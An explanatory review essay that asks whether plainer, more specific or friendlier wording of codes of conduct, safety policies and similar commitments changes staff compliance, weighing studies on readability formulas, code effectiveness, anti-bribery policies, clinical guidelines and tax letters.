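# Does the readability and tone of corporate safety commitments change staff compliance?

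## What would it mean for wording to change what staff do?

Corporate safety commitments are a company's written statements of how its staff will prevent harm and what they must do when something goes wrong. They include codes of conduct, safety policies, operating procedures and, at companies that develop AI, frontier safety frameworks. Writers on plain language and business ethics often advise companies to make these documents shorter, simpler or friendlier, in the belief that staff will then follow them more closely and report problems more readily. This is a claim about compliance, which means doing what a rule requires. A person can know a rule and intend to follow it without complying.

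A code of conduct, sometimes called a code of ethics, is a company's written rules and values for how its staff should behave. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines it as a formal document that a company writes for itself, covering several issues and binding at least its managers and employees. It can be as general as a mission statement or as exact as a list of rules. A typical line might read: "We raise concerns early, and we respect colleagues who raise them."

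An operating procedure gives the steps of a single task. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) used a US Navy manual as test material. One passage in the manual covers washing wool in a ship's laundry. The operator stops the machine while it fills and drains, and runs it at low speed for short periods.

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might say, "If a model can give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon, we will withhold it until stronger safeguards are in place." Outsiders can hold the developer to that commitment, but an engineer running the test also needs details it leaves out, such as the pass mark and whom to call.

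### Readability, specificity and tone

Advice to "write more clearly" tends to treat three properties of a text as one. Readability is how easily people can read the text. Specificity is how exactly a rule states who must do what, when and under which conditions. Tone is the manner of the text with its content held constant, such as whether it is encouraging or prohibiting, warm or formal, firm or hedged.

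Readability has standard measures. Rudolf Flesch, an American advocate of plain English, developed his Reading Ease formula in the early 1940s. It rests on the idea that readers hold the parts of a sentence in mind until they reach its end, so that long sentences and long words both add mental work. The result normally falls between 0 and 100, with higher scores for easier texts:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

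In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch set a minimum score of 60 for plain English. He scored *Reader's Digest* at 65, a standard car insurance policy at 10 and the US tax code at minus 6.

Kincaid and his co-workers later refitted the formula to give an American school grade. They tested 531 Navy enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals, with every fifth word missing, and worked out the reading level at which half the readers could fill in enough of the gaps. A regression on those results produced what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

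Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An invented safety rule might say, in a formal version, "Employees who identify a serious safety problem must communicate it to an appropriate manager at the earliest practicable opportunity." A plain version might be, "If you see a serious safety problem, tell the right manager as soon as you can." The plain version has 16 words and 22 syllables in one sentence, so its Reading Ease is 206.835 − (1.015 × 16) − (84.6 × 22/16), or 74.3. The table also includes a narrower rule for comparison, "If a gas alarm sounds, phone the shift manager within five minutes."

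| Rule | Words | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 19 | 45 | −12.8 | 19.8 |
| Plain | 16 | 22 | 74.3 | 6.9 |
| Gas alarm | 12 | 17 | 74.8 | 5.8 |

Single sentences give more extreme scores than whole passages do, and Kincaid and colleagues considered readability formulas accurate only to within one grade. Even so, the plain rewrite turned a rule that scored worse than the tax code into easy reading. The rule is as vague as before, because neither version settles what counts as serious, which manager is the right one, or how long "as soon as you can" allows. Two careful employees who smell gas could respond differently, one by phoning at once and the other by bringing it up at Monday's meeting. The gas alarm rule settles all three points, and its Reading Ease score is only half a point away from the vague rewrite's.

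The formulas could hardly detect the difference, because they only count words, syllables and sentences. Caroline Jarrett and Ginny Redish, in UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), note that most formulas give "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights" the same score. Redish also recalls testing a lease on tenants who struggled with reading. Her team had replaced the heading "Security Deposit" with "Promise Money", which scored better. The tenants read the new heading easily but were alarmed, because they had never heard of promise money.

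Specific rules also have drawbacks. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, illustrates them with possible rules on when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban on flying after the sixtieth birthday means the same to everybody, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" is short, memorable and close to what the regulator wants, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. Tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately, but would be laborious to apply. Like the age limit, the gas alarm rule can miss other dangers, because it covers only gas alarms.

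Diver also suggests measuring what the readability formulas miss by giving a sample of the intended readers hypothetical cases and asking them to apply the rule. The share who agree with one another indicates how uniform the rule's meaning is, and the share who agree with the rule's author indicates how well it conveys the author's purpose. The time they take indicates how hard the rule is to use.

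Tone can vary while the other two properties stay fixed. "Staff must phone the shift manager within five minutes of a gas alarm" and "We phone the shift manager within five minutes of a gas alarm" set the same action and deadline, but the second uses communal language, meaning "we" and "us" in place of "staff" or "employees". In practice, an edit meant to change only the tone can easily change the duty too. If an editor softens "must" to "should, where possible", the sentence sounds kinder but requires less of staff, so a study comparing the two versions would no longer test tone alone.

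### From the page to the act

For a text to change what employees do, they have to open it, understand it, remember it when it applies, believe that the company enforces it, and act on it even when doing so has downsides. Wording can affect each step to a different degree.

Wording has little effect on whether staff start reading a safety commitment. A clear title or a one-page format may get a few more people to start, but better sentences further down don't help those who never reach them. Kaptein and Schwartz note that handing out a code does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Whether staff read it also depends on having time set aside and a manager who refers to the document.

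Wording affects understanding most directly, and the evidence for that effect is mixed. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a reading test with simpler words and sentences, lowering their average reading level from grade 11.3 to grade 5.5. Across five experiments with Navy recruits, the changes made almost no practical difference to comprehension, a knowledge outcome. The exception was weak readers who had to answer after the text was taken away, and only the simpler vocabulary helped them. According to UXmatters, later analysts found that the rewritten passages had lost the connections that made them coherent.

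Newer studies are more encouraging. At Google, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts or versions that a language model had simplified while trying to preserve the meaning. People given the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, against 44.3% for the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles and 3.5 for legal texts, which are the closest in the study to a company policy. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers of reports simplified with ChatGPT answered 82.2% of questions correctly, against 62.2% for the originals. MIT News reports that people understood and recalled a legal text better once researchers had moved long definitions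 out of the middle of its sentences. These studies all measured understanding or recall rather than behavior. Their results fit with the Navy results if the benefit comes from untangling a text or explaining its terms, with shorter words and sentences as a by-product. The Google study was also large enough to detect a gain of four points, which might be missed or dismissed in a smaller experiment.

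The effect of wording on memory is harder to judge. In the Google study, the advantage of about four points persisted when people could no longer see the text, but they answered within the same survey session, whereas an employee may need a rule eleven months after the annual training. A short, concrete rule should be easier to recall, though regular drills or a notice beside the machine could make recall unnecessary.

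Whether staff believe a commitment will be enforced depends mostly on what they have seen happen. A text can name a penalty and promise to protect people who report problems, but it cannot make that promise credible to staff who remember it being broken. Kaptein and Schwartz describe an exercise by Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) in which students worked through a simulated in-tray. The results suggested that codes affected the students' choices only when backed by sanctions. A simulation is weak evidence about real workplaces, but this one does address the role of enforcement.

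The last step, speaking up, is the risky one for staff, and much of safety depends on it. Speaking up means raising a concern, error or objection with someone inside the organisation who can act on it. (Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing through a formal channel, internal or external.) The person who speaks up may delay a launch, embarrass a friend or anger a boss. Whether people take that risk is thought to depend partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or object without being punished or humiliated. A policy can invite objections, but the team learns whether the organisation means it by seeing what happens to the first person who objects.

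A code's content can have little effect on what people say they would do, as in a 1982 experiment by Ford and co-workers that Kaptein and Schwartz describe. Participants imagined that their boss had made a large calculation error and wanted them to sign the false figures and destroy the true ones. One group read that the company's code did not cover the situation. The other read that the code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' stated decisions differed by only 3%. Ford concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz conclude more narrowly that the manager's influence was greater than the code's, which seems the better reading of a single scenario. The amnesty clause changed the code's substance, and if a new protection changes so few decisions, friendlier phrasing of an existing one is likely to change few as well.

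To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 600 of 1,000 employees open a policy, half of those understand it, 80% of those remember it, half of those believe the company enforces it, and half of those act when doing so is to their disadvantage. That leaves 60 people. A rewrite that raises understanding from 50% to 55% would increase the total to 66. Keeping the old text but raising belief in enforcement from 50% to 75% would increase it to 90. In practice, many employees follow rules they have never read because they copy their colleagues, so the wording doesn't influence them. They are guided by a perceived norm, which is a person's belief about what colleagues commonly do or approve of.

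### What studies measure

Much can go wrong between reading a text and acting on it, so a result means little unless we know which outcome the researchers measured. Knowledge, tested by asking people questions about a text, is the furthest from conduct. Stated intention is the next furthest. It is the usual outcome in a vignette experiment (also called a factorial survey), in which researchers randomly give people different texts and ask what they would do in a described situation. Participants risk nothing by saying they would defy their boss, so their answers may differ from what they would do at work.

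Behaviour in a paid game is better evidence, since participants can earn more by cheating than by being honest. However, the sums are usually small and no one's career is at stake. Behaviour at work is better still, whether an observer records it or it shows up in company data. Real reports of errors, hazards or misconduct are the best evidence of whether staff speak up, but they are also the easiest to misread.

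Much of the older research on codes falls below the middle of this ranking. Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether codes work. Of these, 61% used people's perceptions of practice, and only four used more or less objective data. Questionnaires also tended to produce more favorable results than other methods. One survey measured managers' opinions and found that 91% were satisfied with their own company's code.

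### Comparing companies and counting reports

One way to look for an effect is to compare companies that have different codes and see which have less trouble. Mathews (1987), whose work Kaptein and Schwartz discuss, compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought between 1973 and 1980. She found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because cause could run in either direction. A company facing legal action has an extra reason to write a code, and a company with a code may be an easier target for regulators.

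The effect of wording is even harder to isolate. A company that pays for a clear, friendly code may also train its staff better or employ more patient managers, and its code probably contains different rules. Following one company over time removes some of these differences but introduces others. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a new code was introduced, according to the airport's own records. This figure reflects behaviour at work, but other changes made at the launch could have contributed. The clearest test is to randomly assign two wordings of the same rule to comparable staff and compare what they do.

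Even that test can mislead if the outcome is a count of reports. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a site has 100 hazards one year and staff report 20 of them, then report 30 the next year. The site may now have 150 hazards, with staff still reporting 20% of them. It may still have 100, with staff now reporting 30%. Or it may have only 75, with staff reporting 40%, in which case the site is safer even though its figures look worse. To tell these apart, researchers need a count of problems that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, for instance from inspections, instrument logs or errors planted by the researchers.

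## Do codes of conduct reduce misconduct at all?

Researchers have studied codes of conduct for decades and still disagree about whether they reduce misconduct. Of the 79 studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 35% found that codes work, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. If having a code makes little difference, rewording it will probably make little difference too, unless most codes fail because they are badly written.

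The studies disagree partly because they looked at different things. Some examined statements of values and others examined lists of rules. The outcomes they measured included fraud, child labour and company reputation. Most recorded only whether a company had a code, not what was in it. Kaptein and Schwartz give the example of a 2002 study by Valentine and Fleischman, who looked for an effect of codes on social diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity.

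The studies also used different methods. In an experiment by Hegarty and Sims (1979), 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a marketing simulation. Students who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical decisions than students whose letter did not mention ethics. Kaptein and Schwartz count this as evidence that codes work, but students also learned from the letter what the boss wanted. In Ford's experiment, where the boss wanted dishonesty, the code barely changed participants' stated decisions.

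The one negative result came from a 1994 study by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation, which measured how ethically employees thought people behaved at work. Their perceptions were worse where a company had only a code, and better where it also had training and an ethics office. Staff may think an unsupported code is just for show, or that managers use it to protect themselves if someone breaks the law.

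Research over the following decade did little to settle whether codes reduce misconduct. Of 100 empirical papers on company codes from mid-2005 to mid-2016, close to half dealt mainly with what the codes contained.

### Pooling the results

Counting how many studies found an effect can be misleading, because small studies often miss real effects. If a code reduced the share of employees who break a rule from 20% to 15%, a study comparing 200 employees with the code to 200 without it would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who counted such studies would conclude that codes usually fail, even though every code studied had worked.

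A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging the sizes of the effects. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, combined 63 effects from 36 studies, all from before 2004. For each comparison she wanted the same quantity:

Effect size = (average score with a code − average score without one) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people, so dividing by it puts results from different questionnaires on a common scale. She set the signs so that a positive number always meant more ethical answers or conduct in the group with a code. She then gave more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones.

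Schell-Busey found that codes, enforcement and support from top management all had positive, statistically significant effects on ethical decision-making and behaviour. This is the best evidence that codes have any effect. However, many of the studies she pooled also appear in Kaptein and Schwartz's review, so her result is a better analysis of much the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

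It also has the weaknesses of that evidence. Her outcomes were ethical judgments, stated intentions and behaviour, and even the figures for companies' behaviour came from individuals' reports about their company. She dropped one study that used data on companies' violations because she could not combine it with the others. Most of the studies also relied on respondents to say whether their company had a code. Her search for unpublished work found nothing usable except dissertations. If researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect, her averages are too high.

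*Good apples in good barrels*, a later paper on how personality affects responses to codes, notes that meta-analytic findings favour strong enforcement but rest on a limited number of studies. Schell-Busey could use only six studies. Most of their results came from vignette experiments that told participants whether the company punished an act. Unlike staff at work, the participants did not have to decide whether to believe the threat.

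Another meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), drew on more than 30 years of research into why people make unethical choices at work, covering characteristics of the person, the issue and the organisation. The researchers were surprised to find that several of these factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted the intention to behave unethically. They suggested that some misconduct is impulsive rather than calculated. If so, written rules have a further limitation, because an employee acting on impulse may not stop to think about them.

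### What a survey of American workers adds

If codes have some effect on average, the next question is why some work better than others. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) surveyed 2,390 people who worked for American organisations with more than 200 employees. It asked how often in the past 12 months they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, 15 kinds of misconduct, such as sexual harassment or misleading promises to customers. The outcome was therefore employees' reports of misconduct by others. People are less likely to hide the truth to look good when they are asked about other people's behaviour.

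He also asked whether the organisation had a code and measured five other factors:

- **Content:** how many of 20 issues, such as conflicts of interest, the code covered.
- **Frequency of communication:** how often employees learned about the code through channels such as training, posters and newsletters.
- **Quality of communication:** whether information about the code was available when needed, easy to understand and useful.
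- **Senior management:** whether top managers set a good example, set reasonable goals and responded properly to misconduct.
- **Local management:** the same questions about supervisors and managers in the employee's own unit.

Kaptein then added the factors to a statistical model in steps. The table shows how much of the variation in observed misconduct the model accounted for at each step.

| Added to the model | Variation accounted for so far |
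|---|---|
| Age, sex, workplace location and rank | 0.5% |
| Existence of a code | 2.4% |
| Frequency of communication | 5.1% |
| Quality of communication | 16.0% |
| Content | 17.7% |
| Senior and local management | 30.9% |
| Combinations of these factors | 32.5% |

In *Toward Effective Codes*, the published version of the study, Kaptein (2011) reports that the full model, which uses employees' answers about codes and managers, can predict 32% of the differences in how much misconduct they report. This doesn't mean that a good code cuts misconduct by 32%. Knowing only whether there is a code predicts about 2% of the differences.

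The gain from each factor in the table depends on when it enters the model, so the almost 11 percentage points that quality of communication adds are weaker evidence for clearer codes than they appear. Factors that tend to occur together share much of their predictive power, and the shared part is counted towards whichever factor enters first. Content adds less than two points in the table, but it added more than ten when Kaptein entered it straight after the existence of a code.

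Quality of communication has the same problem, because employees who thought well of their managers also tended to think well of how the company communicated its code. Before the model included managers, a one standard deviation higher rating of quality was associated with 0.33 standard deviations less observed misconduct. With managers included, this fell to 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.37 standard deviations for local managers. Only one of the three questions about quality asked whether information about the code was easy to understand, so the survey gives little evidence that readability matters much by itself. Kaptein notes that he did not study the codes' wording, tone, length or layout.

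The questions about managers also had little to do with the code. They asked, for example, whether managers were approachable when an employee had bad news and whether they would ever authorise illegal conduct to meet a business goal. An organisation could score well on these without having a code. Among employees who gave low ratings to both senior and local managers, misconduct was not significantly related to the code's existence, content or communication. That group was smaller than the full sample, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect, but the result fits the view that staff judge a code by how their managers behave.

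When the model included all the other factors, having a code was associated with slightly more observed misconduct. Kaptein suggests that a code may teach employees to recognise misconduct, so that they notice more of it. Companies with more misconduct may also be more likely to adopt a code. The result is also hard to interpret because the model compares people with and without a code while holding the quality of its communication constant. Employees without a code could not rate its content or communication, and Kaptein treated those answers as missing.

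The survey has two broader limits. Each person supplied both the ratings and the account of misconduct, so a disgruntled employee might give bad marks to everything. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show the direction of cause. For example, a warehouse worker who sees her supervisor ignore a theft might then report misconduct, rate the supervisor poorly and call the code useless. Poor management and a poor code would appear to have led to the theft, when the theft had shaped her opinion of both.

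### Better codes and happier employees

The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* (2025) rates codes on the documents themselves instead of on employees' opinions of them. The institute, a British non-profit, scored the public codes of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. Researchers compared these scores with the companies' ratings on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. The analysis covered 105 companies that had both a public code and at least 20 reviews.

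Companies with better codes had higher overall ratings from employees, but merely having a code made no significant difference. Testing the effect of having a code requires companies without public codes, so the sample for that test must have been wider than the 105. A company without a public code may still have a private one, in which case the comparison was between public and private codes.

The published results don't separate the wording of a code from its substance, so they don't show whether better wording made a difference. *Codes and Culture* (Lawal and Cowton, 2025) gives three of the ten points in its quality score for a code's nature, language and tone, including whether it uses natural language or "legalese", and two for user-friendliness. The other five depend mostly on substance, such as whether the code explains how to raise concerns, forbids retaliation and has the backing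 of senior leaders. A company could therefore gain points by promising to protect people who speak up, without making its code any easier to read.

The ratings also show why the link may not be causal. Of the six aspects of work that employees rated, pay and benefits had the strongest association with code quality. A well-written code doesn't raise salaries, so a more likely explanation is that prosperous, well-run companies pay more and also spend more on their codes. In the institute's 2023 scores, the codes of the 100 largest companies averaged 6.9 out of 10, against 6.3 for the other 250. The researchers controlled for some other factors but could not rule out every difference in how companies are run, and the institute says its methods do not establish cause.

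Even if the link were causal, it would concern employees' satisfaction, not their compliance. People can be happy at a company where they routinely skip safety checks. The institute also sells reviews of companies' codes, so it has a commercial interest in finding that their quality matters.

### A trial in Mexican pawnshops

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. Gómez Alatorre, Cuñado and Ferrero (2022) used it at a non-profit pawnshop chain in Mexico, where every new employee had to read the company's code and sign a promise to follow it. The company worried that staff might read the code without understanding how to use it.

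According to the trial's registration, *Experimental Design Details*, the researchers randomly divided the chain's 206 branches into two equal groups. Staff in one group received seven emails, one every two weeks, that each explained one of the code's values and gave an example of how to apply it. The researchers assigned whole branches because staff who received the emails might discuss them with colleagues in the same branch who were not supposed to receive the explanations.

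Afterwards, employees in both groups read seven vignettes, one for each value, and chose among three courses of action in each. The researchers used these answers to measure understanding of the code and found no evidence that the emails had improved it.

This result counts against the idea that codes fail because staff don't understand them, since the emails explained abstract values with worked examples, much as advocates of plain language recommend. But the researchers could not check whether employees read the emails carefully, so the trial measured only the effect of sending explanations, which is what a company controls. Good explanations may still help people who read them. Employees who had already read and signed the code may also have had little left to learn.

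The paper reports on 519 workers. If they were evenly split between groups, the trial had a good chance of detecting a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one. The registration describes a company of about 1,000 employees with a 95% response rate, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of 519. If about half of the staff are missing from the analysis, the remaining workers may not represent the whole company.

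The trial did not measure conduct, but the same design could. For example, the chain could send the emails to randomly chosen branches and then have auditors revalue a sample of the jewellery pawned there. If staff in those branches had valued it more honestly than staff elsewhere, the chain would have evidence of a change in behaviour.

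## Do shorter and plainer rules get followed more?

The Mexican pawnshop chain sent its staff explanations of an unchanged code, and the researchers measured only understanding. Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less More?*, varied the policy itself and also measured conduct. They randomly assigned 1,235 employees of an international technology company to four groups. One group received a traditional anti-bribery policy with 19 pages of standard legalese, one received a two-page version, one received a single illustrated page with the essential rules, and one received no policy.

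According to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a trade blog post about an earlier draft (which gave the short version as four pages), the company was headquartered in Europe. It had issued a new code of conduct in March 2021 and was preparing its first anti-corruption policy that autumn. Employees read their version for as long as they liked, then took a multiple-choice knowledge test. One question asked which of four situations did not raise a red flag under the policy. Employees also answered questions about perceived norms and played a bribery game for real money, which measured their behaviour.

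None of the three versions, which included a 19-page policy and an infographic, improved knowledge or reduced bribery in the game compared with no policy, and their results did not differ from one another. Perceived norms did predict both outcomes. Employees who saw bribery as normal were more likely to bribe in the game, and those who saw it as unacceptable did better on the test.

### How much the null result rules out

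Like the pawnshop trial, this experiment could have missed a small effect. Groups of equal size would have had about 309 people each. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two such groups, the true difference must be at least:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 309) = 0.23 standard deviations

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of reaching it. If test scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect between two versions would be about 4.5 points. They could easily have missed a gain of 3.5 points, which is what the Google study found for legal texts. Comparing everyone who read a policy with everyone who did not would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 3.7 points.

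Small changes in conduct are even harder to detect. If a quarter of employees bribed in the game, a new version would have had to change that share by about ten percentage points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Asatryan and Antinyan, 2024) pooled experiments on messages to taxpayers and found that simple reminders raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about a quarter. An experiment would need roughly 4,200 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. The bribery experiment therefore makes large benefits from a shorter policy unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones, which could still be worthwhile because rewriting a policy costs little.

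The test may also have been too easy to answer without the policy. Most adults can tell that an envelope of cash for a customs officer is suspicious, but they can't guess the company's limit on the value of gifts or the name of the person who approves exceptions. A test of those details would be more likely to show a benefit from having a policy. If the code introduced that March covered bribery, the group without a policy may also have learned the basics from it. The researchers' own explanation is that people answer such questions from their sense of what others find normal, even if they have just read the policy. That is easier when the questions are about what seems acceptable.

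The game avoids this problem because knowing the right answer does not make people act honestly. But if employees already knew the company disapproved of bribery, none of the versions gave them much new reason to refuse.

The experiment also removed one possible advantage of a short document, because everyone in the three policy groups had to study the text. At work, staff may be more willing to open a single page, and can consult it more easily when a supplier offers them football tickets. But testing people straight after one reading should have helped all three versions.

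The versions differed in length, wording, layout and amount of detail, so even if the infographic had done better, that would not have shown that readability was the cause. The results also come from one policy at one company, in offices where English was the working language. Staff with less exposure to anti-bribery rules might have learned more.

Some compliance professionals would keep their policies even if the result held everywhere, because the policies serve purposes that don't depend on changing anyone's behavior. In Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on Policies*, one reader said a policy gives the company something to point to when it fires an employee. Another thought companies need policies mainly as a signal and to please regulators.

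### Do perceived norms cause the behaviour?

Koebis and his co-authors conclude that people decide how to behave according to what they consider the norm, but their data show only a correlation, because they randomly assigned policies and not employees' beliefs about bribery. Someone who believes that everyone bribes may bribe for that reason, but someone inclined to bribe may also assume that others are too, or claim so as an excuse. Experience could also produce both the belief and the behaviour, as in a salesman who spent ten years in a market where no deal went through without a payment.

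A better test is to change the belief and see whether conduct changes too. The same lead researcher had tried this in Manguzi, a town in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. For *Social norms of corruption in the field*, Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022) put up 20 posters that read "Less and less people from KwaZulu-Natal pay bribes", a claim that national surveys supported. In a mobile laboratory, 311 members of the public estimated how common bribery was and played a bribery game. Of these, 124 took part during the week the posters were up, and 187 took part either before that week or about a month after it.

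People played the game in groups of ten, with five citizens and five officials. Each citizen wanted a certificate worth 35 rand. An honest citizen paid a fee of 15 rand, while a dishonest one offered the official a bribe of 10 rand instead. If the official accepted, each of the ten players lost 2 rand. A successful bribe therefore left the citizen 3 rand and the official 8 rand better off. If all five pairs did it, the officials gained nothing and each citizen ended with 15 rand instead of 20. Every participant decided what to do in both roles.

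While the posters were up, participants thought bribery was less common, but their views on whether it was acceptable did not change significantly. About two thirds considered it inappropriate. The share who both offered and accepted bribes fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the share who did neither rose by 9.5 points. The fall in offers alone was not statistically significant. The fall in accepting bribes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062) until the researchers adjusted for participants' age, sex and education, which made it highly significant (p < 0.001). This result deserves some caution because it depends so much on the adjustment.

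The design was also weaker than random assignment because it compared one week with other weeks in a single town. Another event or a different mix of visitors could explain the change. On the first day of the poster week, 21 of 24 participants gave the same answer about how common bribery was, because colleagues from one office had worked out which answer paid best. The researchers adjusted for that day but could not rule out similar coordination on other days. Beliefs and bribery in the game had returned to their earlier levels by the September sessions.

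The study modestly supports the idea that perceived norms influence conduct. It provides less support for rewriting policies, because the poster contained no rule and any effect it had came from people learning something new about others. A company where rule-breaking is common or growing could not honestly display a similar message.

### Where clearer instructions have helped

Evidence from medicine is more favourable to clear wording. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) compared 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch family doctors with 47 recommendations from national guidelines on problems such as sore throats and high blood pressure. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of decisions and vague ones in 36%. The study measured behaviour at work, but it relied on the doctors' own records of their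 consultations over three months. An independent observer checked the records of four doctors and mostly agreed with them.

The researchers rated how specific the recommendations were. A precise recommendation gave detailed advice on what to do, in which situation and for which patients, and could have long sentences. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a review that covers how to word recommendations, gives "if clinically appropriate" as an example of vague wording.

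Wording may not explain the whole gap between 67% and 36%. Guideline writers may be vague where the evidence is thin or where they disagree, and doctors could have other reasons to ignore such advice. The large number of decisions is also misleading, because wording varies only between the 47 recommendations. Vague recommendations accounted for 18% of the decisions, which would be about eight recommendations if the decisions were evenly spread. A few unpopular ones could have lowered the average considerably. Grol and his co-authors rule out causal conclusions and call for controlled trials.

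Doctors' willingness mattered about as much as clarity. They followed controversial recommendations in 35% of decisions and uncontroversial ones in 68%. They followed advice that required a change of routine in 44% of decisions and advice that did not in 67%. Together, vagueness, controversy and changes of routine accounted for 17% of the variation in compliance.

Michie and Johnston (2004) argued in *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific* that guidelines should specify what to do, who should do it, and when, where and how. When they tried to rewrite an English guideline on schizophrenia in this way, they could not tell whether doctors should encourage treatment in a day hospital or merely offer it. An editor cannot fix that kind of ambiguity until the guideline's writers decide what they want doctors to do.

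Michie and Johnston called such rewriting the simplest and most cost-effective way to get guidelines used, and said ample evidence supported it. Yet they cited an overview of 41 systematic reviews in which no study had tested a change of wording, and suggested that future research compare rewritten guidelines with the originals. Much of their evidence came from the Dutch figures and from psychological research on memory and planning.

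A few experiments have made such comparisons, but they measured weaker outcomes than real treatment. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes an experiment in which Shekelle and colleagues gave doctors either specific or non-specific guidelines and asked which tests they would order for patients in vignettes. Doctors with specific guidelines chose more appropriate tests and fewer inappropriate ones. *Can language enhance physical therapists’ willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* reports a trial with 84 mental health patients in which making a schizophrenia guideline easier to read and act on improved patients' attitudes and their stated intention to follow it. That trial is closer to a test of readability, but it didn't require patients to act on their intention.

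Tax letters provide much stronger evidence, because researchers randomly varied the text and then observed what people did. In *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (2020), De Neve, Imbert and colleagues describe four experiments they ran with the Belgian tax authority, covering the country's income taxpayers over three fiscal years. Their simplified letters were shorter, had less distracting information and highlighted what the reader had to do.

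Among people who had missed the filing deadline, simplified reminders raised filing by 8% compared with the standard reminder. Among late payers, they raised payment by 23%. A simplified tax bill sent to everyone who owed money raised on-time payment by only 0.7%, presumably because many of those people would have paid on time anyway. All three figures are relative increases, based on the tax authority's records of filing and payment.

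Simplification mostly made late payers pay sooner. It raised the payment rate by about ten percentage points at the payment deadline, but by only one point at the end of the process, after the authority had pursued the remaining debtors, in some cases with bailiffs. The researchers estimated that sending simplified letters to all late payers could still have saved €5.4 million in enforcement costs, while the experiment cost €79,511.

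Adding a message about penalties increased compliance further, often by about as much as simplification had. Appeals to civic duty did not help. The letters therefore had a credible threat behind them. They had another advantage over most company policies, because each was sent to a particular person about one task with a deadline. An anti-bribery policy covers many situations, most of which a given employee will never face.

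### Clear rules, punishment and colleagues

Few studies have varied both the clarity of a rule and the circumstances in which people have to follow it. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, did so in a vignette experiment with 374 American managers. The managers read about Alex, a new manager choosing a supplier, who receives an expensive phone from one of the candidate suppliers. They then rated how likely Alex was to keep it, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

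The researchers randomly varied three facts about Alex's company. Its code either required employees to return all gifts or gave only general principles. Breaking the rules could lead either to dismissal or only to a warning and some training. The other managers either returned every gift or accepted them all. The table gives the average ratings.

| Other managers | Punishment | General code | Clear code |
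|---|---|---|---|
| Return gifts | Weak | 2.22 | 1.83 |
| Return gifts | Strong | 1.75 | 1.93 |
| Accept gifts | Weak | 5.18 | 5.00 |
| Accept gifts | Strong | 5.59 | 4.27 |

Colleagues' behavior made by far the largest difference, about three points on average. When colleagues returned gifts, participants expected Alex to do the same whatever the code contained. When colleagues accepted gifts, the clear rule lowered the rated likelihood that Alex would keep the phone by only 0.18 points if the punishment was weak, and by 1.32 points if it was strong. With the clear rule and strong punishment, participants still thought Alex slightly more likely than not to keep the phone.

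Koetz and Hudson also conclude that strong punishment backfires when the rule is unclear and colleagues misbehave, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In that case, the rating rose from 5.18 under weak punishment to 5.59 under strong punishment, a difference that could be chance given the margins of error. They relied instead on a test of whether colleagues' conduct mattered more under strong punishment than under weak punishment. It did, but about half of the extra effect arose because strong punishment lowered the rating from 2.22 to 1.75 when colleagues were honest.

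Because the experiment used a vignette, it measured predictions about a fictional person, not actual behavior. The researchers asked about someone else because people tend to underestimate how much others influence them. Participants also learned exactly what Alex's colleagues did, whereas real employees have to infer it from gossip and a few incidents. Finally, the study did not test plainer wording of the same rule, since only the clear code contained a rule about gifts.

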